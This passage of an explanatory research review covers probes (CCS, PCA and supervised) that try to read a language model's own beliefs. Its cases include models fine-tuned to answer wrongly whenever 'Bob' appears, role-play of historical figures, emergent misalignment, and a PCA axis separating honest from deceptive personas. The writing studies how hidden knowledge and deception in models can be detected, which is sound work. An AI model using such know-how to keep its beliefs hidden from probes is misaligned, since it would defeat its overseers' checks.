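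The paper treats the first kind of probe as showing the model's own belief. This is an interpretation, because the labels record only what is true in the story, and any attentive reader would agree with them, as would the coworker who made the swap. The experiment shows that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts, but not which of the two CCS or PCA would return, since both of the experiment's probes needed labels.

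### A model trained to be wrong for Bob

In Noor's story, a reader can work out both beliefs from the text. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained the disagreement into their models. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". (This Alice is unrelated to the earlier ones.) On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 21 + 14 = 45.

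The main test was deliberately hard. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. They measured each probe's AUROC, $A$, and placed it on a scale between two supervised probes. One predicted Bob's answers and had an average AUROC of 0.53. The other predicted the correct answers in Alice's prompts and reached 0.87. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

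$$\frac{A - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 0.75 | not tested |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA method | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A share of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and a share of 0.15 to about 0.58. The researchers trained CCS and PCA without labels, but used labels to orient the probes and choose a layer.

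None of the probes in the first column were trained on prompts with Bob's name. They still ranked true answers above false ones fairly well in prompts where the model had learned to answer wrongly, so some information about the correct answer persists when the speaker changes. The probes did this best in the middle layers. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes matched the model's output instead of the correct answer.

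We would expect that order whether a model first computes an average opinion and then adjusts it for the speaker, or first works out its own answer and then replaces it with Bob's. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also can't distinguish the truth from what Alice would say, because Alice was always right in the training data.

Encouragingly, Mallen and colleagues found that if a CCS or PCA probe did well on Alice's easy questions, it usually did well on Bob's too and rarely switched to his answers. Supervised probes were less predictable in this respect.

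In the second column, adding unlabelled questions to the training data made both methods much worse. This is more discouraging, since the point of a label-free method is to train on such questions. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

It is less clear what the worse probes had found. A probe that followed Bob would score close to zero on this scale, but so would one that guessed at random, because zero corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53. The larger training set also added both Bob's name and harder questions, and either could have caused the decline.

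The results also depended on the wording of the prompts. With Mistral-7B, PCA trained on all the questions recovered 0.35 of the gap when the prompts used a single wording, but nothing (−0.05) when they used ten or more. When the researchers put the varied texts into a standard format that ended with the question of whether the statement was factually correct, the share rose to 0.67. In the same three conditions, CCS recovered 0.23, −0.05 and 0.39. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to wording on TruthfulQA.

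### Truth according to the preceding sentence

A view can also change with the text for good reasons. Anyone who learns that four children are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond sensibly to context.

They compared two supervised methods with two label-free ones, CCS and a variant called contrast-consistent reflection. The variant looks for a flat boundary in activation space across which the two halves of each contrast pair mirror each other. The researchers placed a statement before each conclusion and described that statement in the prompt as either correct or incorrect. They also tried unrelated statements and strings of random characters.

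For the label-free variant on Llama-2-7b, conclusions that followed from the preceding statement received these average probabilities:

| Dataset | Statement called correct | Statement called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| SNLI (descriptions of pictures) | 0.82 | 0.79 |

With no preceding statement, the average was about 0.5 on both datasets. On the science questions, the probe's output therefore matched what the prompt said. On the picture descriptions, calling the description incorrect made almost no difference. The model can't see the pictures, so it has no independent knowledge of them that could override the prompt. Perhaps merely mentioning children in water makes wet children seem more likely.

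In probes trained without preceding statements, an unrelated statement or random characters often shifted the output about as much as a relevant statement did. This also happened with supervised probes, so the lack of labels can't be the only cause.

Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about specific people to reduce the risk of finding those people's beliefs. They acknowledge that a model's beliefs are still hard to separate from commonly held ones.

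They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version was more likely to represent an earlier assertion as true, even when this conflicted with the model's own evaluation of it. In this respect, instruction tuning seems to have made the model's representation of truth more dependent on the prompt.

### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

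If the truth direction tracks whatever the current speaker believes, it should change when a model plays a historical figure. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each one, they collected false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

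Their probes were supervised. The researchers trained them on ordinary true and false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also let the model assert a false statement, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in the truth score of relevant falsehoods | Falsehoods defended when challenged |
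|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Character training is a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The 0.28 rise for emergent misalignment concerns falsehoods about historical atrocities, so the last row covers different statements from the other two.

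A prompt telling the model to be a historical figure changed its answers completely, and it identified itself as that person every time, but its representation of truth hardly changed. This is some evidence that the model keeps an underlying view while playing a character, at least until deeper training changes that view. After character training, the view did partly change, and the model also denied modern facts much more often.

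The probe's scale, however, is an imperfect measure of belief. Falsehoods that a character would have accepted scored 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning. The training had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, already well above the average falsehood. Many discarded scientific ideas sound plausible, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

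They also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would have accepted from those he would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This suggests that what a character would accept can be recovered separately from what is true, much as Farquhar and colleagues expected. That separation also gives Burns's side some hope. But the researchers used labels to find each direction, and a method without labels could find either one.

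Because the models in this study had instruction training, the steady view might belong to the assistant character that such training creates. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) offer a small hint of this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*. They recorded the average activations of Llama 3.2-3B while it played honest characters, deceptive characters and its default assistant, then applied PCA without labels. The first component separated honest from deceptive characters, and the default assistant lay near the honest ones. PCA could thus place "the model itself" on the same axis as the roles it plays. However, the researchers chose the characters to contrast in honesty, and they studied behaviour rather than opinions.

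### Questions without a right answer

In all these experiments, researchers could check the probe against the facts. They have no such check for political values, and the answer people most want is often the model's own.

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative value claims, which they had edited so that none was objectively right or wrong. They used a version of Llama 3.1 70B without instruction training. They thought a good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and value claims scores in between.

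To measure this, they compared how widely the two sets of scores spread. Let $G$ be the scores for maths and $P$ the scores for politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. The relative confidence on maths is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of a half-and-half mixture of the two sets. If every political claim gets the average maths score, the last two terms are zero and the measure is 100%. If the two sets have identical distributions, the measure is 50%.

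All the label-free methods, and those that used labels from easy questions, scored below 60%. Some of them did well on maths, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the political and maths scores have the same mean, a result below 60% implies that the standard deviation of the political scores is more than 82% of that of the maths scores, so such a method scores claims about gun rights nearly as strongly as claims about arithmetic.

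The measure can also be low when a method doesn't rank any political claim above another. If every political claim gets the same score, and that score is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the average maths score, the measure still falls below 60%. Something like this happened with CCS, which largely separated the examples by dataset, so its low value on the measure isn't good evidence of strong political opinions. Bootstrapped prompting is a clearer case of overconfidence, because it did well on maths and also spread its political scores widely.

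It is debatable whether such confidence is a mistake. If a model really leaned towards one side of a value claim, a method that faithfully reported its views would give that claim an extreme score. Canavan and colleagues count this as a failure because they want the scores to measure truth, and value claims have no agreed truth value. Someone studying the model's attitudes might count it as a success. The measure doesn't distinguish an error from a faithfully reported attitude, and if base models only simulate people, there is no attitude to report.

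### What would a score for "Large companies do more harm than good" mean?

Suppose a CCS probe gives a high score to a left-wing political claim. The model might in some sense agree with the claim. The probe could also be detecting that the claim is left-wing, as most methods did with the statements in LIAR, or that it is about politics and not maths. Or the score could reflect how often people write such sentences.

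Researchers can use maths problems with known answers to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", but this doesn't guarantee that the same end means "agree" for claims about companies. If it doesn't, the probe could make a model that favours companies look hostile to them. Researchers couldn't detect this error from a value claim alone, because it has no correct answer to check against.

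The experiment with the Alice who dislikes capitalism doesn't show what the model itself thinks, because the prompt supplied the dislike. A test of the model's own attitude would have to leave such characters out, or vary them and see what stays the same. Researchers could word the claim and its opposite ("Large companies do more good than harm") in many ways and attribute them to different narrators. They could also train labelled probes for what left-wing and right-wing readers would say, and check whether the CCS score merely follows one of them. If the score passed these checks, they could shift the activations along the probe's direction, as Zhu and colleagues did for a character's beliefs, and see whether the model's advice about companies changed. A positive result would show a stable leaning that affects what the model writes. It would still be an open question whether to call that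 leaning the model's opinion or the opinion of the assistant character it usually plays.
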